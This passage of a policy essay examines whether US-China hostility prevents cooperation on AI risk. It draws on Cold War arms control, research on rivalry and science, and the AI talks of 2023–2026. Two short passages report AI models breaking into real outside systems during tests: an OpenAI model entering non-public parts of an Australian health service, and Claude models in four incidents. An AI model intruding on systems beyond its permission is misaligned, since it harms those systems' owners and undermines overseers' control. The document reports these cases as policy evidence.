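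The table is limited evidence because it contains only eleven cases, most of them between the same two countries, and people remember these cases largely because they were important. The successful rows would look the same whether the superpowers had made five agreements in hostile years out of six attempts or out of fifty. Some of the labels are also debatable. A historian who emphasized the thaw of the early 1970s could argue that SALT I was not made in a hostile period, though the hotline, the test ban and the Antarctic Treaty would still count as evidence of cooperation under hostility.

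Less famous failures suggest that peace helps more than the table implies. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, and Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage. Governments signed an Open Skies Treaty in 1992, after the Cold War. It allowed unarmed flights with agreed sensors, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. The United States left in 2020 and Russia followed in 2021. The same basic proposal therefore failed in a hostile period, succeeded in a friendly one and collapsed when hostility returned. Even this comparison is imperfect, because by 1992 satellites had revealed most of what the aircraft would see, so the flights gave away much less than they would have in 1955.

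### How much of this applies to AI

Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, that private companies develop most of it, and that software is hard to detect. They also note that experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas nobody after Hiroshima doubted what a nuclear bomb could do. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that many researchers don't need the two technologies to be alike. They use nuclear history for its concepts, for warnings about what won't work, and as evidence that governments have seriously considered ambitious plans before. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

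The history of cooperation between rivals is worth studying, but there is less reason to rely on its success rate. Lessons about how governments behave probably carry over to AI best. There is no reason to think that leaders will be less suspicious of an offer that locks in a rival's lead just because it concerns AI, or less tempted to link an AI agreement to a dispute over Taiwan. Lessons from counting missile silos may apply to large data centres, but the Biological Weapons Convention is a more relevant precedent for models, which are easy to copy.

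Nuclear agreements could also tolerate a fair amount of cheating. If Russia had hidden 50 extra warheads under New START, it would have exceeded its limit by about 3%, and the United States would still have been able to destroy Russia. Neither side needed perfect verification, because a small violation could not win a war. An AI agreement could tolerate cheating too, unless a single secret project might prove decisive or escape control. In that case the parties would need to catch almost every violation, and states have never managed that with an enemy, even when hostility was low.

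## What statistics, simulations and surveys show

The superpowers' treaties are famous, which makes them a poor sample of how rivals usually behave. Statistical studies can also include uneventful years and small countries, but AI treaties are too rare to study this way. The studies below count railways, patents and scientific papers instead, so applying their findings to AI requires some justification.

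### Rivalry and the spread of new technology

Anyone who wants to delay a dangerous technology benefits from the resistance that most new technologies meet. Established industries lobby against them, workers fear for their jobs, and governments hesitate. *Technological Change and the International System*, by Milner and Solstad, examines whether competition between states weakens this resistance. It uses more than 80,000 observations of how quickly nearly 160 countries adopted twenty technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, between 1820 and 2008.

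They measure competition by how evenly states share power. Each state's share, $\pi_i$, is its average share of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel. With $n$ states, the concentration of power is

$$C=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \pi_i^2-\frac1n}{1-\frac1n}}.$$

The concentration of power is 0 if all states are equally strong and 1 if one state has all the power. Three states with 40%, 30% and 30% of the world's power would give a concentration of 0.1, and a split of 60%, 20% and 20% would give 0.4. The real figure has ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 over the two centuries.

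In Milner and Solstad's theory, a weak state backs down in a dispute with a much stronger one, but two states of similar strength may both escalate. When states share power more evenly, a government can therefore expect more confrontations with an uncertain outcome. This increases the benefit of being technologically advanced, so the government loses more if it protects an old industry from a new technology.

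When the concentration of power falls by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, the use of a new technology per person grows by about 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%, so it doubles in 12 or 13 years rather than 16 or 17. Changes in concentration also help predict later changes in adoption, but not the other way around. This makes it less likely that technology was driving the distribution of power, although a third factor could still be driving both.

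Sweden shows how the mechanism might work. Its parliament rejected public funding for railways for more than 25 years, and opponents warned, among other things, that trains might spread cholera. Politicians had long known that railways were useful to armies, but the outbreak of the Crimean War in 1853 made defence urgent, and the state soon agreed to fund them. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, railway spending accounted for almost 15% of government revenue.

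If AI follows the same pattern, a government that feels threatened will be less patient with people who want to slow AI down, whether they fear job losses or catastrophe. But competition would also speed up protective technologies. Suppose a protective technology would take 8 years to come into wide use and a dangerous one 10. If competition makes both spread 31% faster, as in Milner and Solstad's main estimate, they would take about 6.1 and 7.6 years, and the protective technology's head start would shrink from 2 years to about 1.5.

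This is limited evidence about AI, because Milner and Solstad study the adoption of existing technologies. They also looked for a link between the concentration of power and when the twenty technologies in their study were invented, and found none. Their results therefore suggest that rivalry would speed up the use of AI in armies, offices and power grids, but are much weaker evidence about whether it would speed up the invention of superintelligence.

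Power can also be concentrated among states that are hostile to each other. Milner and Solstad find more wars and military spending when states share power more evenly, but the relationship is loose. During the Cold War, power was highly concentrated and the two strongest states were bitter enemies. They still cooperated to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, which Milner and Solstad think is easier for a few dominant states than for many. The most advanced AI might therefore be easier to restrict if only two countries can build it than if ten can, however badly the two get along.

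Hostility can also slow technology down by making states reluctant to share it. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models a leading country that decides whether to share a technology with a lagging one, when the technology is useful for both civilian production and weapons. Sharing makes the laggard richer, which leaves more to win in a conflict, but it also leads both countries to arm more. Neither country would object to the transfer if peace were certain, but the leader may do better by refusing if conflict is likely and the gap between them is wide.

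Camacho and colleagues find some support for this in international patent flows between 1995 and 2018. Leading countries transferred less technology to lagging ones when there was conflict, when the technological gap was wide, or when the lagging country had little ability to use the technology. But the study uses sanctions to measure conflict, and sanctions often restrict technology directly, so part of the result may reflect deliberate policy rather than a wider effect of bad relations. The two studies are compatible, because rivalry can make a state want a technology more and make its enemies less willing to supply it.

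The charity Founders Pledge published its *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. The report makes the bolder claim that strategic competition has historically sped up, and sometimes caused, both the development and the deployment of transformative technologies. Milner and Solstad's results support the claim about deployment but not the one about development. However, their twenty technologies are too few to rule out an effect on development, and governments clearly built some weapons because they feared a rival. To show that competition generally drives development, one would also have to count the technologies that were developed without it.

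The report describes seven ways in which competition may affect the risk of catastrophe, by making war or accidents more likely or by spreading dangerous technologies. It concludes that more competition probably raises the risk in most of them, but that the size of these effects is very uncertain, as is whether some of them raise or lower the risk. For example, secrecy might keep a dangerous technology from spreading but also keep outside scientists from noticing that it is unsafe.

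Founders Pledge is also unsure how much anyone can do about the competition itself, since states have strong reasons to compete. Among other options, it suggests research on improving the safety culture of government bureaucracies, which would not require better relations between the powers.

### Scientists and the chill between the United States and China

Relations between the United States and China have worsened since about 2016, which lets researchers follow the same two countries from a warmer period into a colder one. In 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against espionage and technology theft. It led to charges in 77 cases and ended in 2022. Also in 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began asking universities about scientists who had failed to disclose foreign support.

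In *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024) studied how the NIH investigations affected life scientists in the United States. They compared 35,140 scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all from other countries. They used difference-in-differences, a method that tests whether the gap between two groups changes after an event.

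Citations to papers in PubMed, a database of medical research, fell by 0.97 on a logarithmic scale in the first group and by 0.88 in the second. Both fell because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. The first group's extra drop of 0.09 is a loss of about 9% that the papers' age alone can't explain. After adjusting for differences between the scientists, Jia and colleagues put the loss at 10.1%. The number of papers fell by only 2.1%, so scientists in the first group mostly kept publishing, but their work had less influence.

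By July 2021 the NIH had disclosed investigations of 214 scientists. Even if all of them had been in the first group, they would have made up 0.6% of it, far too few to explain the whole decline directly. In interviews with Jia and colleagues, scientists described losing funding, having fewer Chinese students and collaborators, and avoiding new projects with China. Scientists also seemed to find it hard to replace Chinese partners with partners from other countries.

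The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and Chinese partners, so Covid-19 is unlikely to have caused most of it. But the estimate compares two groups of scientists and doesn't measure what American science lost overall. If some grants moved from the first group to the second, for instance, the difference between them would exaggerate the total loss. The study also ends in 2021 and covers only the life sciences.

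The investigations were a government policy that threatened people's careers, so the study can't separate the effect of that threat from the effect of hostile relations. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) try to separate the two in *Building a Wall Around Science*, using publication records and CVs that scientists had posted online, including those of 129,223 people who began doctorates between 2008 and 2019. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who graduated in the United States became 4% less likely to stay. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the country became 8–11% less productive and were 10% more likely to stop publishing.

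Many of these changes started around 2016, when American politicians talked about China in more hostile terms but had not yet taken most of the concrete measures. The changes also affected people whom the measures were unlikely to target, such as ethnically Chinese scientists from other countries and people who were probably Chinese-American. Chinese applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states, but the refusal rate for student visas apparently did not rise. Flynn and colleagues conclude that people were reacting to hostility they perceived rather than to exclusion by the government.

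This is probably the best evidence that the geopolitical climate has an effect of its own, but it has weaknesses. An algorithm guessed people's ethnicity from their names, and the Chinese government was also trying to attract scientists home. Flynn and colleagues used control groups and looked for sudden breaks in the trends to account for gradual changes like that recruitment effort. They can't fully rule out that China became more attractive around the same time, but that would not easily explain why many students went to other English-speaking countries instead.

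The harm was uneven. Researchers in China who had relied on American science published about as much as before, although they cited less American work, especially recent frontier work. A government that lets relations deteriorate to protect its lead may therefore lose some of the people who maintain that lead.

These findings also complicate the Cold War lesson that undemanding forms of cooperation survive hostility best. A hotline needs only two willing governments. Ordinary scientific collaboration requires little from governments, but it depends on thousands of people deciding that it is worth the risk to their careers, and they may withdraw without being told to. Joint research on AI safety could be fragile for the same reason, even where both governments officially approve.

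### Joint research on AI

The trend in AI research is less clear because studies measure different things. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found that joint American and Chinese papers on AI rose by 3% in 2021, while joint papers in all fields fell by 5%. Each country was the other's largest partner in AI, but this doesn't necessarily show a close relationship, because two countries that produce much of the world's research would share many papers even if their scientists chose foreign partners at random.

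Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, make that comparison with chance, using AI articles from 1990 to 2021. They find that the United States and China have long been drifting apart, both in whom they write papers with and in what they cite. Between 2017 and 2021, the United States had significant collaborative links with 46 countries and China with 17, mostly its neighbours and allies. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) reports that, across science as a whole, the tendency of American and Chinese scientists to work together was already minimal and has weakened further since 2015. The recent hostility therefore can't have started the separation, though it may have sped it up.

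In a larger study with more recent data, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and found that international collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021, when relations were already strained. They call the years since 2022 a "strategic bifurcation". Papers often appear years after their authors begin working together, so political changes are likely to affect publications with some delay.

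Data on China's foreign collaborations suggest that geopolitical tension does not reduce cooperation in AI more than in less sensitive fields. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization of Science*, finds that the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell in every field after 2018. It fell by 3–6 percentage points in computer science, engineering and other fields with military uses, and by 8–24 points in fields such as psychology and nursing. Wagner attributes the difference to scientists putting up with extra paperwork and suspicion for valuable partnerships and dropping the less useful ones.

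Wagner's figures imply that China published more papers with foreign co-authors in 2025 (about 230,000) than in 2018 (about 140,000). Their share of China's papers still fell from 23% to 18% because purely Chinese papers increased even faster. China's scientific growth may therefore have contributed to both the falling share and worse relations with the US, since it gives Chinese scientists less need for foreign partners and Washington more reason to see China as a rival. If so, part of the fall in the share would remain even if diplomacy improved.

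Wagner's data cover partners from all countries, so scientists may have kept up the numbers by replacing Americans with Europeans, for example. Wagner makes no claim about what caused the changes, and published papers don't show partnerships that scientists were too nervous to start.

Wagner also looks for signs that scientists disguised sensitive work. In samples of computer science papers from before and after 2018, the word "jamming" became 51% less common in papers with a Chinese author but 382% more common worldwide. Words like "agriculture" and "education" rose much faster in the Chinese papers. This could be camouflage, but scientists hiding sensitive work would probably also avoid the word "drone", which increased by 629% in the Chinese papers and 147% worldwide. A change in research topics could explain much of the pattern.

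More recent counts come from NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. WIRED journalist Will Knight found that American and Chinese institutions jointly wrote 141 of the 5,290 papers at the 2025 conference, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. Joint papers were a small share in both years, and the drop from 3.0% to 2.7% could be due to chance.

Knight also found that 106 Chinese papers involved Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Scientists can evidently build on a rival country's research without collaborating with anyone there. A method for making AI safer could spread the same way, as long as its inventors published it and others could use it without their help.

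Hostility can disrupt even this kind of exchange. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), NeurIPS announced in March 2026 that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under American sanctions. The year before, Chinese scientists had overtaken Americans in the number of papers presented there. These counts all cover AI research as a whole, so they don't show whether joint safety work is doing better or worse than the rest. It could be doing better because both countries benefit from it, or worse because it relies on a few people who know each other.

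### What people do in simulated races

Because publication counts can't show how governments would behave close to superintelligence, researchers sometimes use role-playing exercises. In Intelligence Rising, participants play governments and AI companies over several simulated years. Its organizers reported in 2024, after 43 games, that players repeatedly reached international agreements and then had trouble keeping them. Unexpected crises could also dramatically change the direction of a game. Some critics of MIRI's proposed halt had similar trouble with agreements in their war games.

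Such exercises are good for finding overlooked problems in a plan. A player may notice, for example, that a treaty limits training runs but allows a state to steal a finished model. The exercises can also suggest hypotheses, such as that a crisis leads to agreements more reliably than goodwill does. But they can't show how likely an agreement is in reality.

One reason is that the designers build part of the answer into the game. Agreements will tend to last if the rules give inspectors a 90% chance of catching a cheat, and to collapse if the chance is 20%. Participants also know that nobody will die, they don't face voters or generals, and they may be playing partly for fun. People who sign up for a game about AI risk are probably more worried about it than the average government minister.

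The number of games is also small. If agreements held in 5 out of 20 games, the observed success rate would be 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 10% to 50%. Repeating the game with the same organizers and similar players would narrow this range but would not make the game more realistic.

Organizers could learn more by changing one thing at a time. They might tell half the groups that the rival's leader had recently threatened war and the other half that relations were calm, while keeping everything else, including the technical danger, the same. Comparing the players' choices would show whether hostility affects them, but would not predict what Washington and Beijing will do.

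### Asking the people who approve cooperation

A survey experiment can vary a research partner's country while holding everything else constant. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) asked 1,249 American officials, think-tank staff and international relations scholars, as well as 7,154 scientists in the United States, to judge a research proposal with a foreign partner. They told all respondents that the project had passed peer review, was unclassified and was not subject to export controls, and randomly assigned them to read that the partner was in either Germany or China.

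| Respondents | Partner | Fund without conditions | Fund with conditions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy professionals | Germany | 68.2% | 29.6% | 2.3% |
| Policy professionals | China | 27.6% | 59.8% | 12.6% |
| Scientists | Germany | 47.5% | 50.9% | 1.9% |
| Scientists | China | 29.7% | 65.8% | 4.5% |

Having a Chinese partner lowered unconditional support for the proposal by about 41 points among policy professionals and 18 among scientists. Most of the effect was a shift from unconditional to conditional support, and 87% of the policy professionals would still have funded the proposal on some terms. When the partner was Chinese, respondents more often wanted to screen for military ties and forbid uses in surveillance. Scientists also more often required the project to serve a global public good, such as health or the climate.

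This is encouraging for cooperation with safeguards, since even people who distrust China seem willing to discuss terms. But each condition adds delay and paperwork, and Furnas and colleagues point out that most scientists have no training in assessing security risks. Organizers could still give up on a project that nearly everyone would approve in principle.

The penalty was about the same for robotics, batteries and biotechnology, and only slightly smaller for environmental science. Respondents were apparently reacting to China in general rather than to the research's military value. Asian scientists in the United States showed the same gap as others, which makes ethnic prejudice a less likely explanation. In Wagner's publication data, however, the declines were smallest in the sensitive fields. Both findings can be true, because the people who approve projects may be equally suspicious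 of every field while scientists put up with the suspicion only where the work is worth it.

The survey and the publication data mostly show the same effects of hostility on research. Hostility makes people more cautious and more demanding and drives some away, but much cooperation continues. Peace therefore helps research cooperation but isn't necessary for it. This evidence doesn't extend easily to limits on AI, because a limit requires each side to give something up and believe that the other has done the same, while a joint research project gives both sides something new.

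Germany is also an unusually trusted partner, so comparing China with, say, Brazil might give a smaller gap in support. Furnas and colleagues surveyed only people in the United States, but an agreement with China would need support there too. They varied the partner country but not how they described it, so they didn't test whether calling China a threat would reduce support further.

The same method would work for AI agreements. Researchers could show officials in both countries the same proposed limit on training runs, and randomly vary whether the other government is described as hostile or cooperative and whether the proposal includes inspections. If inspections restored most of the support lost when the other government was described as hostile, that would be good evidence that verification can substitute for friendly relations, at least in the view of the people who would have to approve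 the deal.

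## US-China talks on AI from 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI since 2023, through a cautious thaw in relations, a trade war and a truce. Their talks show how the same two states behave when relations are better and worse, although a handful of meetings is a small sample.

### Talks under Biden, 2023 and 2024

Relations were bad when the talks began. China had cut off several channels for military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was used for spying, and in October it tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China.

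Two weeks after the new chip rules, officials from both countries attended the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in England. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it committed them to very little. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, agreed that governments would help test new models before release. Distrust probably helped keep China out of the testing agreement, though it hadn't stopped China from signing the declaration.

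On 15 November 2023 President Joe Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to restore military contacts and start government talks on AI. Officials held the first talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. On the same day Biden announced a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars. The two governments do not seem to have held a second round before he left office.

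The two governments had more success when they asked less of each other. In 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the UN General Assembly, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI, though neither was binding. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did so even though China had broken off nuclear talks earlier that year. But neither government is known to have wanted a computer to make that decision, and the statement included no way to check compliance, both of which make it similar to the ban on blinding lasers.

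### The tariff conflict of 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model much closer to the best American ones than many people in Washington had expected. The following month about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement at an AI summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. At the summit, the new American vice-president, JD Vance, warned against excessive regulation and against working with authoritarian governments on AI. Hostility to China may have contributed to the refusal, but so did a general dislike of AI rules.

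The trade war followed, and by April American tariffs on most Chinese goods had reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%. The two sides lowered them in May and nearly raised them again in October, when China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronics and weapons need. On 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year truce. The truce was still fragile a month later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who would later lead the American side on AI, said that the two countries would always be rivals but could do some things together.

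No formal government talks on AI safety seem to have taken place during the conflict. Hostility could explain this, but so could the change of American president in 2025, since the new president cared less about AI safety than his predecessor. China continued to express interest. In July it proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation, and its account of the Busan meeting listed AI among the fields where the two countries could work together.

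### From Beijing to Washington

Trump was visiting Beijing on 14 May 2026 when Lawder (2026) reported, in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, that the two delegations were discussing AI and would set up a protocol to stop criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. The two governments also agreed to begin new talks on AI safety. A month before the visit, Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and banks were hurrying to fix the weaknesses it had exposed.

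Relations between the leaders were warmer than relations between the two countries. At the summit, Xi warned that mishandling Taiwan could lead to conflict. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that in late June Bessent threatened retaliation against any attempt to use supply chains as a weapon. A month later, the Trump administration announced plans to ban Chinese robots and power inverters as security threats. *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (Axios, 2026) reports that the leaders had signed no new deals in Beijing, and that China reportedly planned to sell missiles to Iran, which had been at war with the United States.

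According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued for talking anyway because the discussions would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This motive gets stronger as suspicion grows, but it also gives China a reason to say as little as possible.

American rhetoric hardened again in early September. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, which is close to maximum hostility in the race models. A week later, *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China that weekend. The two governments announced an agreement on 25 and 26 September.

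Some of Bessent's language was probably meant for an American audience or for bargaining. Even so, Washington still seems to have feared a Chinese victory when it agreed to an incident channel. Low hostility therefore doesn't seem necessary, at least for that kind of agreement.

### What the September agreement contains

Xi's state visit to Washington lasted from 23 to 25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' nearly identical descriptions of their agreement. The two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They didn't agree to limit what anyone may build.

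The White House and Chinese descriptions differ in two details. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. It said both leaders had adopted the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government continued to write "AI". The White House also promised the next exchange "by November 2026", which would allow an earlier meeting, while China promised it "in November 2026".

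The third element, a memorandum on preventing crises between the two militaries and communicating during them, isn't specific to AI. According to the Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the two sides agreed to sign it but had not yet done so, and the Chinese statement gave few details. It could still matter for AI if, say, one side's autonomous drone strayed into the other's airspace, because officers would need to explain the error within minutes.

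The leaders also extended the trade truce by two months. Their agreement left out the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, the dispute that would have required concessions from both sides. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists those restrictions among the disputes still unresolved in November.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements about the incident channel don't specify who would staff it, which incidents would justify an alert, or what either government should do after receiving one. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

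Vagueness does not necessarily make the channel useless, since the Cold War hotline also left leaders to judge when to use it. But during the Cold War each government controlled its own missiles and would normally have known if it had launched one, whereas a company is likely to learn of an AI accident before its government does. OpenAI, for example, said that during an internal exercise in June 2026 one of its models entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were not open to the public. A government can pass on a warning only if the company tells it in time, so the channel needs a working arrangement between each government and its AI companies as well as one between the two governments.

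The other government then has to believe the warning. Suppose Beijing discovers that an American AI system has broken into a Chinese power company, and at first thinks there is a 20% chance that this was an accident. Washington then reports that it was. If Washington always reports accidents, and would falsely describe a deliberate attack as an accident with probability $f$, the chance that it really was an accident becomes

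$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.8f}.$$

If $f$ is 10%, Beijing should now think an accident 71% likely. If $f$ is 50%, it should still think an attack twice as likely as an accident. A warning is therefore much weaker evidence between governments that routinely lie to each other, even if both answer the phone. They could partly make up for this by agreeing in advance on what evidence to send, such as records of what the system was told to do, because convincing records are harder to fake than a short message. This would expose some technical information, so each side would have to decide beforehand how much it was willing to reveal.

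### The November dialogue

The first AI discussion under Trump came before the agreement. On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" during the latest round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only within those consultations, as officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in 2024. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reported that Bessent had called the talks "very successful".

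One advantage of the arrangement is that trade officials meet often and have the attention of both leaders. But a dispute over tariffs or rare earths that stops the trade talks could stop the AI talks too, and either side could stall one set of talks to get concessions in the other.

Bessent set out his expectations for November in a speech in New York. He wanted the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command, according to Lawder and Freifeld (2026) in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. China's public summary of the agreement mentioned neither topic. On the same day, 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials had talked at a technical level and heard each other's perspectives but had nothing to announce. He called the talks "a work in progress" (IANS, *US-China AI talks still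 unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

It is unclear whether the formal dialogue then took place. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for the Chinese news outlet Caixin. There seems to be no public report of a session or its result. The two sides may have met without announcing it, or the White House may consider that the technical talks fulfilled its promise of an exchange "by November".

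Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The scope of this agreement is uncertain because Bessent, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a single drone choosing a target, while the second might cover little more than starting a war. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises a broader and less specific appeal from Xi, who wanted both governments to deal with the dangers AI poses to security and to make sure that people stay in charge of it.

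Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The leaders still met and were visibly friendly. This suggests that modest talks can coexist with measures meant to hold the other side back, at least while both leaders want the talks to continue.

### Thaw, alarm or American strength

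There are three common explanations for why the talks happened. The first is that relations improved, the second that AI became frightening, and the third that the American lead brought China to the table. The dates help to separate the first two:

| Date | Step on AI | Wider relations | Recent alarm about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley declaration, then agreement to hold talks | Poor but starting to improve | General worry |
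| May 2024 | Geneva talks, without a joint result | Leaders in contact, new tariffs the same day | General worry |
| November 2024 | Statement on nuclear weapons | Leaders in contact, nuclear talks suspended | General worry |
| 2025 | No known formal talks | Trade war, then truce | Surprise at DeepSeek's progress |
| May 2026 | Agreement to start new talks | Truce, with tension over Taiwan | Mythos and its hacking ability |
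| September 2026 | Dialogue and incident channel | Friendly leaders, hostile policies | AI systems had broken into real computers |
| November 2026 | Humans in military decisions, by Bessent's account | Friendly leaders, new chip restrictions | AI-assisted cyberattacks |

The thaw explanation best fits the timing of the talks. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI after their leaders resumed contact in 2023, apparently held none during the trade war, and returned to the subject after the truce. However, the thaw that matters here is fairly narrow. The leaders were willing to meet, but their governments kept restricting each other's technology and preparing for a possible conflict over Taiwan.

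The summits may also have mattered more than the goodwill. Leaders who meet several times a year need something to announce, and an incident channel commits them to little. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, said in Shenzhen that both sides might choose something relatively easy in order to show results and build trust. He was talking about farm trade, which he considered simpler than AI, but a channel with no thresholds or limits is also relatively easy to agree on.

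The US and Chinese governments agreed to the talks in May 2026, so the AI incidents of that summer can't have started them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The company disclosed these cases between 30 July and 9 September. The incidents did not cause the leaders to meet either, because Bessent had said in November 2025 that he expected as many as four meetings.

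The summer's incidents may well have changed what the governments discussed. In May, they planned to keep terrorists and criminals from misusing powerful models. In September, they planned to warn each other about serious incidents, which Bessent described as involving each side's own models. One would expect this change after a summer in which models caused trouble without terrorists being involved. But EconoTimes mentions an earlier plan for incident alerts, so the idea may be older than the incidents.

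Public alarm was also growing for other reasons. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest in September, and that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI slowed some of their work. Yet Trump said that month that "whoever wins with AI wins". Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that they value AI so much in their competition that aggressive joint action is very difficult. Shared danger seems to have led the two countries to discuss AI but not to agree on limits.

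At the Beijing summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries could have useful discussions "because we are in the lead", and he doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were equally far ahead (*China Economy*, 2026). He also said the United States would put its own practices and values into AI and spread them around the world.

His argument is plausible in one respect, because a state that is ahead can reveal how it tests models without immediately losing its advantage, and a state that is behind has more to learn. The launch of Mythos also gave China a recent reason to worry about what American models could do. The argument fits 2025 too, when DeepSeek made the American lead look smaller and there were apparently no talks.

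However, the United States has been ahead throughout this period, whether or not China was talking, so the lead alone can't explain the timing. Changes in the size of the lead might, but they coincided with other possible causes. The gap seemed to narrow in the same year as the trade war, and Mythos was both a display of American strength and a new danger to everyone. Testing Bessent's claim properly would require a period in which China was ahead, and there hasn't been one. Bessent also has an interest in the argument, because it makes competition with China look like a way to get cooperation.

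The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan is a reason for caution about American terms in particular. If Washington presents AI safety as a set of American rules for the rest of the world, Beijing might see an attempt to lock in an American lead, as Moscow did in the Baruch Plan. Beijing has accepted a dialogue and a channel, neither of which locks in a lead.

The Chinese government explains the agreement differently and gives the American lead no role. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) attributes the agreement to the consensus the leaders reached during the state visit. The Commerce Ministry said the September trade and AI talks followed the leaders' guidance and the principles of mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and win-win cooperation. Xi told Trump in Washington that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. Three days after the visit ended, China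 called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

This is close to the thaw explanation, but a government that had agreed to talks out of weakness or fear would say the same thing. China's earlier behaviour is better evidence. Before Mythos existed, China had already signed the Bletchley declaration and the Paris statement, and had named AI as a field for cooperation at Busan. Its willingness to discuss AI therefore seems to have been fairly steady, while Washington's changed more, with a new president in 2025 and growing alarm in 2026. The timing of the talks may have depended mainly on when the Americans were interested, although China could be more eager to sign statements than to accept obligations.

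A clearer test may come soon, since the trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If it lapses and the two governments still use the incident channel, that will be good evidence that the channel doesn't depend on the thaw. If a tariff dispute stops the AI talks, they will seem to have been mostly part of the trade relationship.

### Wider efforts in the same month

Other negotiations involved states on much worse terms with each other. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Experts have two years to write a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the governments left open whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path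 to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules.

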